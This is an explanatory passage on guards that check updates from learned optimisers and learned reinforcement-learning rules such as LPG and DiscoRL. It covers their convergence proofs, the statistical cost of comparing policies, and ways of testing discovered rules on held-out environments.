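A guard leaves the learned method unchanged but checks each update before accepting it. *Safeguarded Learned Convex Optimization* (2020) applies a learned update when a safeguard condition holds and a conventional formula when it does not. In *A Simple Guard for Learned Optimizers*, Vítků, Prémont-Schwarz and Feyereisl (2022) use a simpler test. They compare the losses after the learned and conventional updates and keep the update with the lower loss.

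For example, if the loss is ½w², with w = 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, gradient descent moves w to 0.9 and reduces the loss from 0.5 to 0.405. If the learned optimiser proposes 0.5, the guard accepts it, because the loss would be 0.125. If it proposes −1.2, the loss would be 0.72, so the guard uses gradient descent instead. The loss shrinks by at least 19% per step whatever the learned optimiser proposes.

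Vítků and colleagues prove that the guarded method converges to the minimum if the loss is smooth and strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount. The learning rate must also be small enough, and it must decrease over time if the gradients are noisy. The proof assumes the guard compares the true losses.

In the experiments, both optimisers took ten steps from the same weights, and the guard compared the results on ten fresh batches. Ten steps were necessary because the learned optimiser typically made the loss worse before improving it. On the meta-training dataset, the learned optimiser made fast progress for about 1,000 steps and then diverged, while the guarded version kept improving. On a larger image classifier, the learned optimiser failed almost immediately, and the guarded version behaved like ordinary gradient descent.

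The guard made mistakes when the remaining differences were small. In one task, the guarded optimiser began to diverge after about 20,000 steps because the noise in ten batches exceeded the difference between the two losses. Using more batches fixed the problem.

This difficulty would be much greater in reinforcement learning. In a supervised task, the guard can score both optimisers on the same examples, but two policies create different experience, so it has to run each of them to measure its return. Suppose one policy's average return is 0.01 higher and returns have a standard deviation of 1 between episodes. The guard then needs 80,000 episodes with each policy to reduce the standard error of the comparison to half the true difference. Repeating the comparison at every update in a lifetime of 2,340 updates would add about 374 million episodes.

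Apparently nobody has published such a guard for LPG or DiscoRL. The existing proof would not cover one, because return is not a convex function of a network's weights and a deep A2C agent has no convergence guarantee to preserve. The comparison would also cover only a short horizon, like LPG's truncated meta-gradient, so the guard would reject exploration that raises return only much later.

With LPG, a guard that switches to A2C also requires the agent to learn a value function for A2C while it keeps training y for the learned rule. DiscoRL's agents already estimate action values, q, so a guard could use them to check updates without running extra episodes. Kuba and colleagues prove that a new policy is at least as good as the old one everywhere if, in every state, its expected action value is at least as high as the old policy's, with both computed from the old policy's exact action values.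 A guard could therefore reject DiscoRL's policy target whenever it lowers the average of q. However, errors in q would make this check less reliable, and it would still discourage exploration.

A designer could avoid most of these problems by training one agent with the learned rule and another with A2C, then keeping the better one. This roughly doubles the compute needed for training, but it requires only one comparison, so the designer can run enough episodes to make that comparison reliable. If the scores use the true rewards, the comparison can also reveal that the rule has learned the wrong objective. This safeguard works only in the environment where both agents trained, and only if A2C does reasonably well there.

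A guard's guarantee also covers only the code branches included in the proof. *Safeguarded Learning-Assisted Nonlinear Conjugate Gradient Methods* (2026) describes an optimiser that verifies even its fallback steps before accepting them. If no step passes, an optional emergency branch can continue using a heuristic, but the paper excludes this branch from its convergence guarantee.

*Data-Driven Performance Guarantees for Classical and Learned Optimizers* (2024) uses data to bound how well an optimiser will do on new problems. This statistical approach does not require the optimiser to converge on every possible problem, and it can be combined with guards.

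### Testing before use

Testing a discovered rule requires environments that did not influence it. *DiscoGen* (2026) automatically generates tasks for systems that discover machine-learning algorithms, and includes a fixed evaluation set called DiscoBench. In one demonstration, optimising a discovery system's instructions on more tasks improved its results, including on tasks outside the range used for optimisation.

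*DiscoGen* evaluates the system that searches for algorithms, so a good score does not guarantee that every algorithm it produces is good. The paper also acknowledges that contamination remains a problem, because a language model may have already seen a test dataset and its proposals may then rely on memorized solutions. A frozen rule like LPG is not trained on text about its tests, but people can still use test results to choose the rule. Oh and colleagues selected LPG's rule partly by its scores on Breakout and Boxing.

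New levels from a familiar generator are a limited test of a rule, because they have the same range of rewards as the generator's other levels. Holding out a whole family of environments, such as all the delayed chains, is a stronger test, but each family then counts as roughly one independent case. Even if a rule succeeded in 30 out of 30 independently drawn environments, its failure rate could still be as high as 9.5%, at 95% confidence.

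Changing one condition at a time, such as the reward scale or the controls, as Luo did, is better for finding causes, but it can miss failures that appear only when conditions change together. Disco103's agents coped with longer episodes in CatchLong and with tiny rewards in ordinary Catch, but they learned little when Luo combined the two. Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical, because ten conditions with three settings each give 59,049 combinations.

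A designer who worries about a particular wrong objective can build a test in which that objective leads to different behaviour from the right one. The gamble would expose a rule that clips rewards at 1. A rule that passes each reward through tanh(0.05r) would pass this test, but under it a reward of 100 counts only 20 times as much as a reward of 1. An agent trained with that rule would wrongly choose the certain reward over a 2% chance of 100, which has the same mean of 2 as the original gamble.
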